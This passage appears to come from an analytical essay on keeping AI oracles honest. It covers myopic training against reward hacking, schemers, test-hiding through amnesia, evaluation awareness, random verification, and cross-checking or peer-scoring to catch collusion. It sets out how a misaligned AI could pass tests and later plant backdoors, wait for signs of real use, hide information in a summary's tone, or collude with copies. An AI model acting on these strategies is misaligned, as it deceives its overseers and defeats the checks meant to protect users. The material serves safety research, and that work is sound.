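The overseer has to predict whether the step will help before seeing how it turns out. The aim is to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns undeserved reward through steps that work only in combination. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its present reward and approval but none to influence later ones. The agent can still gain by fooling the overseer about the present step.

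They compared the two kinds of training in three settings. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests and then sloppy programs that passed them. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests. The results held across ten runs of each method.

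In the second setting, the same model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model rarely set off the monitor, yet it scored higher than it could have without knowing nationality. It had learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it wrote a favourable summary. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it warned that the same figures needed "careful consideration". The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality in any of its five runs.

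The tone of the summary works much like the number 417 in the pumping-station software. One step writes something that looks innocent to a reader, and a later step acts on it. Ordinary training taught the model to do this because the reward for the decision also reinforced whatever in the summary had led to it.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then score twice. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) reanalysed data released by Farquhar and colleagues and found that ordinary training led to this trick 91.5% of the time and MONA never did.

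The protection depends on where the approval comes from. In another loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used a frozen model's decision on each summary as the approval. The agent again learned to hide nationality in its tone, because the frozen model responded to the tone. A firm that grades each of its oracle's routines by how well the finished controller runs would make the same mistake. To avoid it, the firm would have to grade the message-sending routine on its own merits, before the message-reading routine exists.

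An overseer who can judge every step well is expensive, so Heath tried replacing the overseer with a learned model. The model estimated how likely a move was to belong to the intended behaviour and how likely it was to belong to the trick, and the difference served as approval. In the best run, the agent never used the trick, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, against 99.9% with perfect approval. These were pilot runs of at most about 3,000 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Because the agent mostly failed at the task, the result doesn't show that it would leave the camera alone once it became competent.

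Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025. It can't prevent a hack that takes a single step, such as a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected outputs. It also gives up good strategies that the overseer can't follow. Their example is AlphaGo's Move 37, which looked like a blunder to top Go players until it helped to win the game. MONA removes an incentive from training, but the trained model could still have long-term plans of its own.

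### Goals that reach beyond the episode

Carlsmith calls a goal of that kind a beyond-episode goal. Suppose developers train a model to collect gold coins, scoring it only on those it collects within ten minutes. The model might learn to want as many coins as possible within the ten minutes, or as many as possible over all time. Either goal can earn the maximum score, and nothing that happens after the ten minutes affects training, so training has no direct way to correct the second goal. It could even favour the second goal if that were simpler to learn. Carlsmith compares this with evolution, which has been running for only a few billion years yet has produced some people who care about what happens in a trillion years.

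A model whose goal extends beyond the current episode may realise that developers will alter it if it scores badly. It then has a reason to seek high reward in every episode so that its goal survives. Carlsmith calls such a model a schemer. A model that only wants reward in the current episode is easier to catch, because it will reveal bad intentions if the developers offer it a reward for doing so. A schemer may recognise the offer as a test and decline.

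Developers have begun to measure how closely models track reward, but not yet why they do. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the program that grades the model rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reversed the two. They then gave each copy a programming task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

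A late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. More training had made the model follow the grader more closely, even against its developers' wishes.

An episodic design needs a system that cares about its reward, so in one respect this result is what the designers would hope for. But a model that wants reward for its own sake and one that uses reward to protect another goal both do what they believe the grader rewards, so the test can't distinguish them, as Højmark and colleagues note.

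An oracle that wants only its reward and one with a goal in the outside world would eventually behave differently in a counterfactual setup. The first cares about the one answer in a hundred that is erased unread, while the second cares about the ninety-nine that people read. The second can't tell in advance which answers will be erased, and a manipulative answer would earn less reward if erased, so it has reason to forecast accurately for years. It would give a false answer only when a single chance to mislead its readers was worth more than the reward it risked.

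## Using amnesia to hide whether a task is a test

An oracle with goals in the outside world can give good answers when it suspects a test and misbehave later. Operators can hide the difference between tests and real tasks by resetting the oracle after every question and making test questions look like real ones. The oracle then can't tell whether it is facing the first test, the fiftieth or the real task.

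Game theorists call this condition imperfect recall. A decision maker with imperfect recall loses information it once held, including information about its past actions.

### The absent-minded driver

The standard example comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A man in a bar plans his drive home. The second exit on the highway leads home, which is worth 4 to him. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. He knows that when he reaches an exit, he won't be able to tell which one it is or remember whether he has already passed one.

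He can't follow the plan "continue, then exit", because both exits look the same to him. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He does better by leaving the choice to chance. If he exits with probability *x* each time, his average payoff is

4*x*(1 − *x*) + (1 − *x*)².

Tossing a coin at each exit gives 1.25. The best choice is to exit one time in three, which gives 4/3.

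When the driver reaches an exit, he wants to change his plan. He always reaches the first exit and, under his plan, reaches the second two times in three, so it seems reasonable to put the chance that this is the first at 0.6. If he now works out the best probability of exiting to use from here on, he gets two in three. Yet he has learned nothing since he left the bar, because he already knew he would reach an exit.

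In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry replied that planning and acting involve different considerations but don't conflict. *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* (Gilboa, 1997) argues for describing such problems so that nobody faces the same decision twice on one path. One way to do this is to treat the driver at each exit as a separate person who controls only the present choice and takes the other driver's choice as given. Suppose the other driver exits one time in three. Exiting now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 at the first exit and 1 at the second, for an average of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so neither driver has a reason to leave the original plan.

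Piccione and Rubinstein also mention an older reading, which they credit to Isbell (1957). In this reading, the decision maker is an organisation whose many agents share the same interests, act on different occasions and follow one simple instruction. An oracle that operators reset after every question fits this reading well, since each run is one of the agents and the oracle's parameters contain the instruction.

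### Hiding the real task among tests

*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) turns the driver's problem into a safety measure. Operators have one real task for an AI, which may be aligned with them or misaligned. They can't tell which it is, and they can't restrict what it does or punish it. They can give it *N* tests that look exactly like the real task, then decide whether to deploy it on the real one. In each test and in the real task, the AI gives either a good answer or a bad one, such as a routine with a backdoor. In tests, the operators can tell which. The AI understands this arrangement but remembers none of its earlier answers.

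Only deployment affects anyone's payoff:

| | Operators and aligned AI | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed, good answer | *G* | −1 |
| Deployed, bad answer | −1 | *R* |
| Not deployed | 0 | 0 |

*G* and *R* are positive numbers. The −1 in the last column means that a misaligned AI would rather not be deployed than do the real task well. Chen and colleagues chose this as a worst case.

If the AI could recognise the tests, it would pass them all and then give a bad answer to the real task. Without memory or clues, it can only choose one probability *g* of giving a good answer and use it every time. It would pass the tests but end up with −1 if it always gave good answers, and it would never get the real task if it always gave bad ones. It therefore mixes the two, which helps the operators. The AI sometimes gives a bad answer in a test and exposes itself, which is the *screening effect*.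 If it passes the tests, it may still give a good answer to the real task, which is the *disciplining effect*.

Suppose the operators deploy the AI only if all *N* test answers are good. It passes with probability *g*ᴺ, and deployment is then worth (1 − *g*)*R* − *g* to a misaligned AI. It chooses *g* to maximise

*g*ᴺ × [(1 − *g*)*R* − *g*],

and Chen and colleagues show that the best choice is

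*g* = [*N*/(*N* + 1)] × [*R*/(*R* + 1)].

With *R* = 1 and a single test, *g* is 0.25, so a misaligned AI passes a quarter of the time. With ten tests, *g* rises to about 0.45, because any given question is more likely to be a test. But the AI has to give ten good answers in a row, which has a probability of about 0.0004. Chen and colleagues prove that adding tests always lowers the chance that a misaligned AI passes.

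The number of tests needed depends on how much the AI stands to gain from one bad answer. If *R* is 99, the same formula gives a pass rate of about 35% for ten tests and 14% for a hundred. It takes a thousand tests to bring the rate below 2 in 100,000.

The result also depends on how much the AI dislikes doing good work. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, consider a coding assistant that faces 1,000 tests and then 10,000 real uses. If it wrote vulnerable code at a fixed rate of 1%, it would almost certainly fail. A tester who started with even odds that it was misaligned would, after a clean record, put the odds below 1 in 20,000. But a strategic AI can choose its rate. If it values writing secure code the same as not being deployed, its best strategy is to write vulnerable code about once in a thousand tasks. It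 then passes 37% of the time, and when it passes, it plants about ten vulnerabilities in real use, where one may be enough to take over a machine. With more tests, it would write vulnerable code less often, but its pass rate would stay near 37%.

An AI that likes being deployed even when it has to behave is much easier to control. Suppose it values giving a good answer to the real task at 1 and a bad one at 10. Under the all-good rule, nine tests are enough to make always giving good answers its best strategy.

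### What the operators have to promise

A misaligned AI may still be worth deploying if it behaves well often enough. The operators gain on average if the probability that it gives a good answer is above 1/(*G* + 1), and the AI gains if that probability is below *R*/(*R* + 1). When *R* is at most 1/*G*, no probability benefits both, so the best the operators can hope for is to screen the AI out.

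When *R* is larger, the operators and a misaligned AI can reach a kind of bargain. For example, with *G* = 1 and *R* = 4, both sides benefit if the probability of a good answer is between 0.5 and 0.8. The operators run many tests and promise to deploy the AI if slightly under 80% of its answers are good. A misaligned AI then gives good answers just often enough to pass, and the operators gain about 0.6 on average from deploying it.

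This works only if the operators can commit to the rule. Once they know that even a misaligned AI is worth deploying, they have no reason to reject it for a poor test result. An AI that foresaw this would always give bad answers. Without this commitment, the operators can still use the tests for screening, but they never do better than if they could identify the aligned AIs and deploy only those.

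Operators could also leave the AI's memory intact and pick the number of tests at random. Suppose any number from 0 to 99 is equally likely. If *R* is 1, a misaligned AI does best to give a bad answer immediately, and the operators catch it 99 times in 100. In the remaining case, the number drawn is 0, and they have to hand over the real task without any test, knowing that a misaligned AI will give a bad answer.

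Operators who think misalignment is likely would want to back out at that point. Chen and colleagues prove that if the AI remembers everything and the operators can't commit to a plan in advance, testing doesn't help them. At the last possible stage, a misaligned AI knows the task is real and gives a bad answer. The operators would therefore deploy the AI at that stage only if they had been willing to trust it without tests. Amnesia removes this problem because the AI never knows it has reached the last stage.

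### Clues about which task is real

Tests rarely look exactly like real use, so an AI may see clues about whether it is being tested. Chen and colleagues prove that operators who can commit to a rule can still screen out a misaligned AI, as long as every possible clue has at least some fixed chance of appearing in each test. To gain from deployment, the AI has to risk a bad answer after at least one kind of clue. With enough tests, that clue will appear in one of them and the AI will reveal that it is misaligned.

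Operators need more tests to catch an AI that has good clues about which tasks are tests. Suppose an AI gives a bad answer only when a task looks real to it. If it mistakes one test in ten for a real task, it has about a 0.5% chance of passing fifty tests. If it mistakes only one in a thousand, that chance rises to about 95%, and the operators need thousands of tests to catch it.

A clue that never appears in tests can make testing useless. Kovařík and colleagues call a sure sign of either testing or real use a "smoking gun". An AI that expects such a sign in real use can give good answers whenever it is unsure and wait for a task it knows is real. In Chen and colleagues' version of this case, with many tests, waiting becomes the best strategy once the chance of a sure sign in the real task is above 1/(*R* + 1). This threshold is one half if *R* is 1 but only 1% if *R* is 99, so the AIs with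 the most to gain from a bad answer will wait for even a small chance of a sure sign.

A system can behave this way without reasoning about tests. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to eliminate fast-replicating digital organisms by checking replication rates in particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate fast everywhere except in the test episodes.

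### How well language models recognise tests

Researchers measure how well language models recognise tests by showing them transcripts and asking whether each comes from a test or from real use. They usually report AUROC, the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Needham and colleagues ran the first large study of this kind in 2025, testing nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of models working as agents. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that the best model still scored below a simple human baseline.

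*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) updated the method with 746 newer transcripts and chose the questions separately for each model, since wording that works for one can fail for another. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest overall. Stronger models have come out since, so the current figure is probably higher.

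Part of what the models detect may have little to do with testing. Li and colleagues found that all the models they compared rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use. Which model wrote a transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings of real conversations.

A score of 0.89 still leaves a good deal of overlap between tests and real use. The average score matters less for Chen and colleagues' result than whether some real tasks look unlike anything in the tests. An AI with a mediocre score could still wait for such a task.

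The scores also come from asking models directly, which shows what they can recognise but not whether they think about it unprompted. Developers often search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Li and colleagues report that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They treat this rate as a lower bound on recognition, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) supports this with its finding that, in all six models studied, a simple classifier using the model's internal activity could separate test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7.

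Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studies 37 open models and treats whether a model detects a test and how detection affects its safety behaviour as separate questions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often a model took covert actions. In other experiments that altered models' internal activity, the size and direction of the effect varied by model.

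Developers can make tests more realistic by building them from real conversations. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes removing identifying details from the opening of a real conversation and having the new model continue it. Models then suspect a test about as often as they do in ordinary use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model remarked on testing in the developer's safety tests and in ordinary traffic. The rates were similar except on attempts to talk the model out of its rules, where the model sometimes pointed out the attempt.

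That comparison is the right one for Chen and colleagues' scheme. An AI's suspicion that it is being tested does no harm to the scheme, as long as it is no more common in tests than in real use. But the Beam comparison covers only suspicions that the model writes down.

A boxed oracle should be easier to test this way than an agent with internet access, because it sees only the text its operators give it. The operators can replay last year's real questions word for word, and a reset oracle won't remember them.

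### Verifying answers at random

Tests also need answers that the operators can judge, and this can give the AI a clue. If a company asks its oracle about a bridge that has stood for ten years and then about a reactor that nobody knows how to build, the oracle can guess which question is the test. Chen and colleagues expect that the most valuable tasks may often be the hardest to check and to imitate. A misaligned AI could also limit itself to harm that the operators can't detect. In Kovařík and colleagues' model, an AI with that option never gives an honest answer, because it can always do a little damage without risk.

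Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested in 2012 that operators choose at random which of the oracle's answers to verify. If they choose only after the oracle has replied, nothing in the question can reveal whether its answer will be verified, because nobody knows yet. Every real question is then also a possible test, so the operators don't need to invent realistic test questions.

The protection depends on how many lies the oracle needs to tell. Suppose the operators verify one answer in ten before using it, and always recognise a lie when they check. A plan that needs thirty false answers goes undetected about 4% of the time, but a single lie goes undetected 90% of the time. To guard against a single decisive lie, the operators have to verify nearly every answer that could do serious damage. Random verification also fails if the oracle can tell which questions nobody can check, because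 it can lie on those without being caught even if they are selected.

### Simulating the other player

A company deciding whether to trust an AI could run a copy and see what it does. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, analyse this using an example in which a company offers Alice an AI to manage her $100,000 in savings. If the company has instructed the AI to cooperate, Alice and the company each gain $25,000. If it has instructed the AI to cheat, the company takes all her savings. Alice refuses the offer if she has no way to check which instruction the AI was given.

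Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI and learn what it will do. In one stable outcome, she simulates five times in six and otherwise trusts blindly, while the company cheats 7% of the time. Alice gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000. If simulation becomes cheaper, the company cheats less, but Alice doesn't simulate more often. At a price of $1,000, the company would cheat 1% of the time.

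The analysis assumes that the AI can't tell whether it is in a simulation, or can't act on the knowledge. It also assumes that simulation reveals exactly what the AI will do. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) drops the second assumption and lets Alice learn only the AI's probabilities. In this version of the game, she can gain $20,000 or lose $100,000. The company can supply an AI that cooperates just over 83% of the time, which is barely enough for Alice to trust it once she has paid for the simulation. She then can't recover the cost of simulating, so she goes back to refusing. Simulation helps again if Alice can trust the AI partially, for example by limiting both her profit and what it could steal. The company then has to offer an AI that cooperates about 88% of the time to win her full trust.

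Operators of an oracle that mixes good and bad answers face the same difficulty. Even if they knew its *g* exactly, they wouldn't know what it would do next. If they trusted it partially, they would start it on tasks where one bad answer does limited damage.

### One policy across separate runs

Chen and colleagues assume that the AI follows the plan that is best across all its runs, like the absent-minded driver who keeps to the plan he made in the bar. A run that gives a good answer in a test gains nothing itself, but it helps a later run, which won't remember the test, to reach the real task and do harm there.

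A misaligned AI that cared only about its own run would be easy to catch. It would lose nothing by giving a bad answer in a test and would gain by giving one in the real task, so it would always give one and fail the first test. Hiding which tasks are tests is useful against an AI whose runs work for each other, which is also the kind of AI that Ord's reset is weakest against.

An AI would also be easier to catch if it changed its plan at the last moment, as the driver was tempted to. With one test and *R* = 1, it plans to give a good answer with probability *g* = 0.25. When a question arrives, it puts the chance of a test at 0.8. If it then reconsiders, it lowers *g* to 0.125, which halves its chance of passing. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers might deliberately build in such inconsistent reasoning. That would take more control over how an AI reasons than their model otherwise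 gives the operators.

A shared policy can also set conditions for lying, not just a probability. For example, separate runs could all follow the rule "lie only about pumping stations that serve more than a million people". If the tests never include such a station, every tested run passes, but any run that encounters one in real use will lie.

Uncertainty about being in a test can also help different AIs cooperate. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes two AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, where each gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Before they choose, a device shows them a simulation of their own encounter. The simulated pair first watches a simulation too, and so on, with a 1% chance at each level that the device refuses and the chain ends. Only the real pair's choices count, but the simulated pairs can't tell that they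 are simulated, and every pair cares about the real outcome.

An AI in this position has only a 1% chance of being the real one. If it defects and turns out to be in a simulation, the pair of AIs watching that simulation will see this and may defect in response. Both AIs can therefore settle on cooperating as long as every simulation they have watched shows cooperation. Kovarik and colleagues prove that this is strategically equivalent to a repeated game with an uncertain end, which allows many kinds of cooperation and some unfair bargains. Such cooperation is collusion if the two AIs are oracles that are supposed to check each other.

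This cooperation depends on each AI seeing what the simulated pairs did, so operators can prevent it by withholding the simulations. That wouldn't stop AIs that follow functional decision theory. Such an AI chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, so two copies could cooperate without observing each other.

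## Comparing answers from several systems to catch a lie

Resets, separate rewards and hidden tests do little against a single false answer that nobody can check, such as a "no" when the software company asks whether a supplier's routine contains a security hole. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed a method in 2012 under the heading "Schelling points of multiple OAIs" (oracle AIs). The operators put the same question to several oracles that can't communicate, then compare the answers. An oracle that wants to lie unnoticed has to guess which lie the others will tell. The truth is a safer choice, because each oracle can work it out alone and expect the others to do the same.

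### Why the truth stands out

A Schelling point, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, is a choice that people who can't communicate tend to settle on because it stands out to all of them. Suppose two friends have agreed to meet at a station on Saturday but forgot to set a time, and neither can reach the other. Any time would work if both chose it, but they will probably both go at noon, because each expects the other to think of noon too.

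Suppose the company asks several oracles which of 200 routines contains a hole, and the right answer is 88. Two oracles that each picked a wrong number at random would match one time in 199. But oracles choosing lies that were likely to match would pick a number that stands out, perhaps 1 or 100.

The 2012 proposal therefore calls for oracles that have different source code and don't know how they differ, which makes it hard for any of them to work out what stands out to the others. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* adds that the oracles should also have different motivations and not know each other's. An oracle that wants the project to fail and one that wants routine 88 to stay in use would prefer different lies. Hiding these differences is one of the few cases in which the paper describes limiting an oracle's knowledge as useful. Drexler has since set out broader conditions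 for diversity.

Cross-checking oracles should work best on questions that have one right answer among many possible ones. A yes-or-no question has only one false answer, so oracles that decide to lie will match without having to guess. This conflicts with the advice to keep an oracle's answers as short as possible. Long answers cause the opposite problem, since two honest oracles asked to write the same routine will write different code. One way to compare long answers is to break them into separate claims. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang et al., 2026) describes a system that splits a language model's draft summary of several documents into single claims, determines each source's position on every claim and filters out the unreliable sources.

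### When a lie is worth the risk

Suppose an oracle gains 1 if it lies and every other system tells the same lie. It loses 10 if it lies and any other answer differs, and it gets 0 for telling the truth. If *p* is the chance of a full match, lying is worth

*p* − 10(1 − *p*),

which is above 0 only if *p* is greater than 10/11, or about 0.909.

If four other systems each match independently with probability *q*, they all match with probability *q*⁴. Lying is then worthwhile only if *q* is above about 0.976. With nine other systems, *q* has to be above 0.989.

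These figures assume that the systems are independent. If the four others are identical deterministic copies of each other, a liar that guesses one answer has guessed all four, and the threshold drops back to 0.909. If they are identical deterministic copies of the liar itself, their answers will always match the liar's, and adding more copies won't make the lie any riskier. Comparing answers also wouldn't reveal an honest mistake that all the systems make.

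The example also assumes that an honest oracle is never penalized for a disagreement. But operators who see two different answers may not know which one is false. Suppose they shut down every system when the answers differ, and each system counts this as a loss of 10. Let *L* be the chance that all the others tell the lie an oracle is considering, and *T* the chance that they all tell the truth. Lying is now worth 11*L* − 10 and honesty is worth 10*T* − 10, so lying is better whenever *L* is more than 10/11 of *T*. An oracle that thinks the others are as likely to lie together as to be honest together should lie. To keep the higher threshold, the operators have to find out which oracles were honest and spare them.

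### What to do when the answers differ

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom recognised that the answer that would please the listener can stand out, as well as the true one. If the company's managers have already paid for the supplier's routine, every oracle may be able to tell that they hope to hear it is safe. Oracles with quite different code could agree on that answer, since they could infer it from the question or from what they know about people.

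They also warned against discarding the questions on which the oracles disagree, because this lets a liar choose which questions get dropped. Suppose four of five oracles report a hole in a routine and the fifth wants the routine installed. The fifth can't make the others call the routine safe, but it can get their warning discarded by disagreeing.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom suggests using several oracles with slightly different code and information, and a simple mechanism that shows people the answers only if they all agree. He expects this to reduce the risk of manipulation only slightly. A manipulative answer reaches people only if every oracle gives it, but any one oracle can also block an answer by disagreeing.

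The 2012 paper favors using the comparison as an alarm. When the answers differ, the operators conclude that something is wrong with at least one oracle and stop the project. This prevents a lying oracle from getting a single question dropped while the work continues. However, honest mistakes can also set off the alarm. If five honest oracles each make an independent mistake on one question in a hundred, about 5% of questions will trigger it, and the project is almost certain to stop within a hundred questions. The alarm is therefore practical only for questions on which honest systems almost never disagree. The shorter companion paper calls this whole group of methods "probably too uncertain to rely on".

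### Paying for informative agreement

Economists and computer scientists have studied a similar problem in crowdsourcing, where a company pays many strangers to label pictures or grade essays but can't check their work. *Peer prediction* schemes set each person's pay by comparing their reports with other people's.

Rewarding oracles just for agreeing doesn't work. Suppose two oracles examine 100 routines, ten of which contain a hole. If both answer "safe" every time, they always agree, and the company learns nothing. The original peer prediction mechanism made honesty an equilibrium, meaning that each participant does best by being honest if the others are. But *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) points out that the mechanism required full knowledge of the participants' shared prior beliefs, and that some of its other equilibria gave higher rewards than honesty.

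Later mechanisms reward only agreement that carries information. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) describes one approach, in which each participant's reward is the mutual information between the two sets of reports, a measure in bits of how much one set reveals about the other. For the 100 routines, the reward is about 47 bits if both oracles find and report all ten holes, and 0 if both always say "safe".

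The empty report is still an equilibrium. An oracle whose partner always says "safe" earns 0 whatever it reports, so it has no reason to report anything informative. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) calls such equilibria a long-standing concern. Its mechanism doesn't remove them, but it ensures that they yield a lower reward than honesty and that no equilibrium yields a higher one.

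That may not be enough to deter an oracle with goals of its own. If both oracles hide the same one of the ten holes, their reward falls only from 47 bits to 44. An oracle that had a use for the hole could easily accept the loss.

The guarantees also assume that each participant reports on a private observation, but two oracles that read the same files share much more information than this allows. Suppose half of the routines have names that begin with A to M, and both oracles report a hole in exactly those routines. Their reports then share 100 bits, more than twice as many as honest reports would share, but may contain no information about security.

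Crowd workers who copy their answers from a language model can similarly agree with each other without having done the work. *Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* treats this as a form of collusion and measures how closely workers' answers are related after accounting for the language model's own labels. The company could in the same way discount agreement that file names explain, but only if it suspected that the oracles were using them.

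### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to the training and evaluation of language models. Several models answer a question, and a separate model, called the expert, helps to score them. The expert can be much weaker than the models it scores. To score model A against model B:

1. The expert estimates how likely B's answer is without seeing A's.
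2. It reads A's answer and estimates the likelihood of B's answer again.
3. A's score is the logarithm of the second estimate minus the logarithm of the first.

A scores about 0.69 if its answer doubles the estimate and about −0.69 if its answer halves it. The procedure repeats this for every pair of models and every expert, and does not require anyone to know the right answer.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium when all the models share the same prior beliefs, and that no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher reward. If their beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium as long as there are enough models and experts and all of them come from the same population. In one example, their formula requires about 1,500 models and as many experts to be 95% sure that no model could gain more than 0.1 by lying. This example assumes that there are four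 possible answers, that no model thinks an answer more than 2.7 times as likely as another model does, and that learning one answer never changes the odds of another by more than that factor.

Qiu and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers that earned high peer prediction scores, using an expert with only 135 million parameters. This restored most of the lost accuracy. Training on the verdicts of an ordinary AI judge with 7 billion parameters restored less.

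Weak experts were often better than strong ones at giving correct answers higher scores. Qiu and colleagues explain that an expert that can't solve a problem has to rely more on the answer it reads, so a misleading answer makes its prediction worse and gets a lower score. In one comparison, the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct was 0.19 for an expert with half a billion parameters and −0.16 for one with 7 billion, meaning the larger expert tended to score correct answers slightly lower. Operators would therefore need to test an expert on questions with known answers before relying on it.

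The theorems cover a model that lies alone, and Qiu and colleagues describe collusion as a problem that needs further research. They tested groups of four copies of one Llama model, instructing some to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest copies scored higher when only one copy was deceptive, but deceptive copies scored higher when they made up at least half the group. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest copies still scored higher in an evenly split group, and results were mixed with three deceivers. Even then, a deceptive copy would generally have raised its own score by switching to honesty while the others kept lying.

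The deceptive copies had no chance to coordinate their answers. Having the same parameters and similar instructions was apparently enough to make one copy's false answers useful for predicting another's.

### Setting two predictors against each other

When the question is a forecast, operators eventually learn the outcome and can score each predictor for accuracy. Predictors can still gain by colluding, even when each is scored separately. Suppose one thinks a pump has a 20% chance of failing, another thinks 40%, and each one's penalty is its squared error. If both report 30%, their combined penalty is 0.02 lower whether or not the pump fails, and the operators never learn that they disagreed. *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (2024) presents two scoring mechanisms under which no group can misreport so that at least one member expects a higher score and none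 expects a lower one.

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2025) uses competition to solve a different problem, which arises when people base a decision on the forecasts. In one example, a certain type of hospital patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. The doctors ask for a forecast under each option, then choose an option, and the predictor earns a score only for its forecast for that option.

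Suppose the predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. If it truthfully reports that 90% of patients would die without extra care and 20% would die with it, the doctors give the extra care, and its average score is about −0.50. But if it falsely claims that 95% would die with extra care, the doctors withhold that care, and its accurate forecast of 90% earns an average of about −0.33, because nearly certain deaths are easier to predict. Nobody would discover the lie, since no patient would receive the extra care.

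Hudson proposes asking two predictors and giving each its own score minus the other's. For each option, the doctors believe the more favourable forecast. If both predictors are honest, each has an expected score of 0 whatever the doctors choose, so neither gains by steering them towards the more predictable option. If both claim that care would kill 95% of patients, either can gain by reporting the true 20% instead. The doctors then give the care, and the honest predictor beats the other by about 1.9 on average.

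Hudson proves that if both predictors know the true probabilities, honesty is an equilibrium and the doctors choose the best option in every equilibrium. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind can achieve that. The predictors have no incentive to lie about the option the doctors reject, though their forecasts for it may still be inaccurate.

In a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson trained models in a setting that rewarded them for influencing the decision. With ordinary scoring, they became very accurate about whichever action the decision maker chose, but their accuracy across all actions fell sharply after an early rise. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy improved, and the decision maker got better outcomes. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it.

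Hudson's proof concerns what one predictor could gain by changing its answer while the other's stays the same, so it assumes that the two don't cooperate. The simulation relied on a similar assumption, because the training treated the opposing prediction as fixed. If the predictors can cooperate, the scores do little to discourage a shared lie. Two predictors that both lie about the extra care get 0 each, the same as if both were honest. Either could gain 1.9 by betraying the other, but predictors that shared a goal outside the game might prefer to keep lying.

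The proof also assumes that the predictors have the same information. If one has none and rates all outcomes equally likely, it subtracts the same amount from its opponent's score whatever the doctors choose, so the opponent again has a reason to steer them. Zero-sum scoring therefore works best with predictors that have the same information, unlike the 2012 cross-check, which works best with oracles that differ.

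Hudson's fuller account, *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, suggests using copies of one model, which would have the same beliefs. This works if the copies follow causal decision theory, the rule of choosing the act whose effects are best. Each copy then regards only its own answer as under its control, even though the other copy will give the same one. Hudson considers it an open problem to ensure that models reason this way and keep doing so. A copy that reasoned differently might conclude that if it deviated, the other copy would too, so it could not win the 1.9.

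## Why copies make the same mistakes

Suppose a company asks two oracles whether a supplier's routine contains a security hole, and both wrongly answer no. They may have made unrelated mistakes that led to the same answer by chance. They may share a flaw, such as a gap in what they learned, that makes both miss holes of this kind. Or both may have found the hole and followed the same strategy of hiding it. Only the last explanation requires the oracles to lie, so even honest oracles can agree on a wrong answer.

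Several oracles rarely miss the same hole by chance alone. If each misses one hole in a hundred and their mistakes are unrelated, two oracles both miss a given hole one time in 10,000, and five all miss it one time in ten billion. But if systems fail on the same questions more often than independence predicts, their errors are correlated, and extra systems add much less protection.

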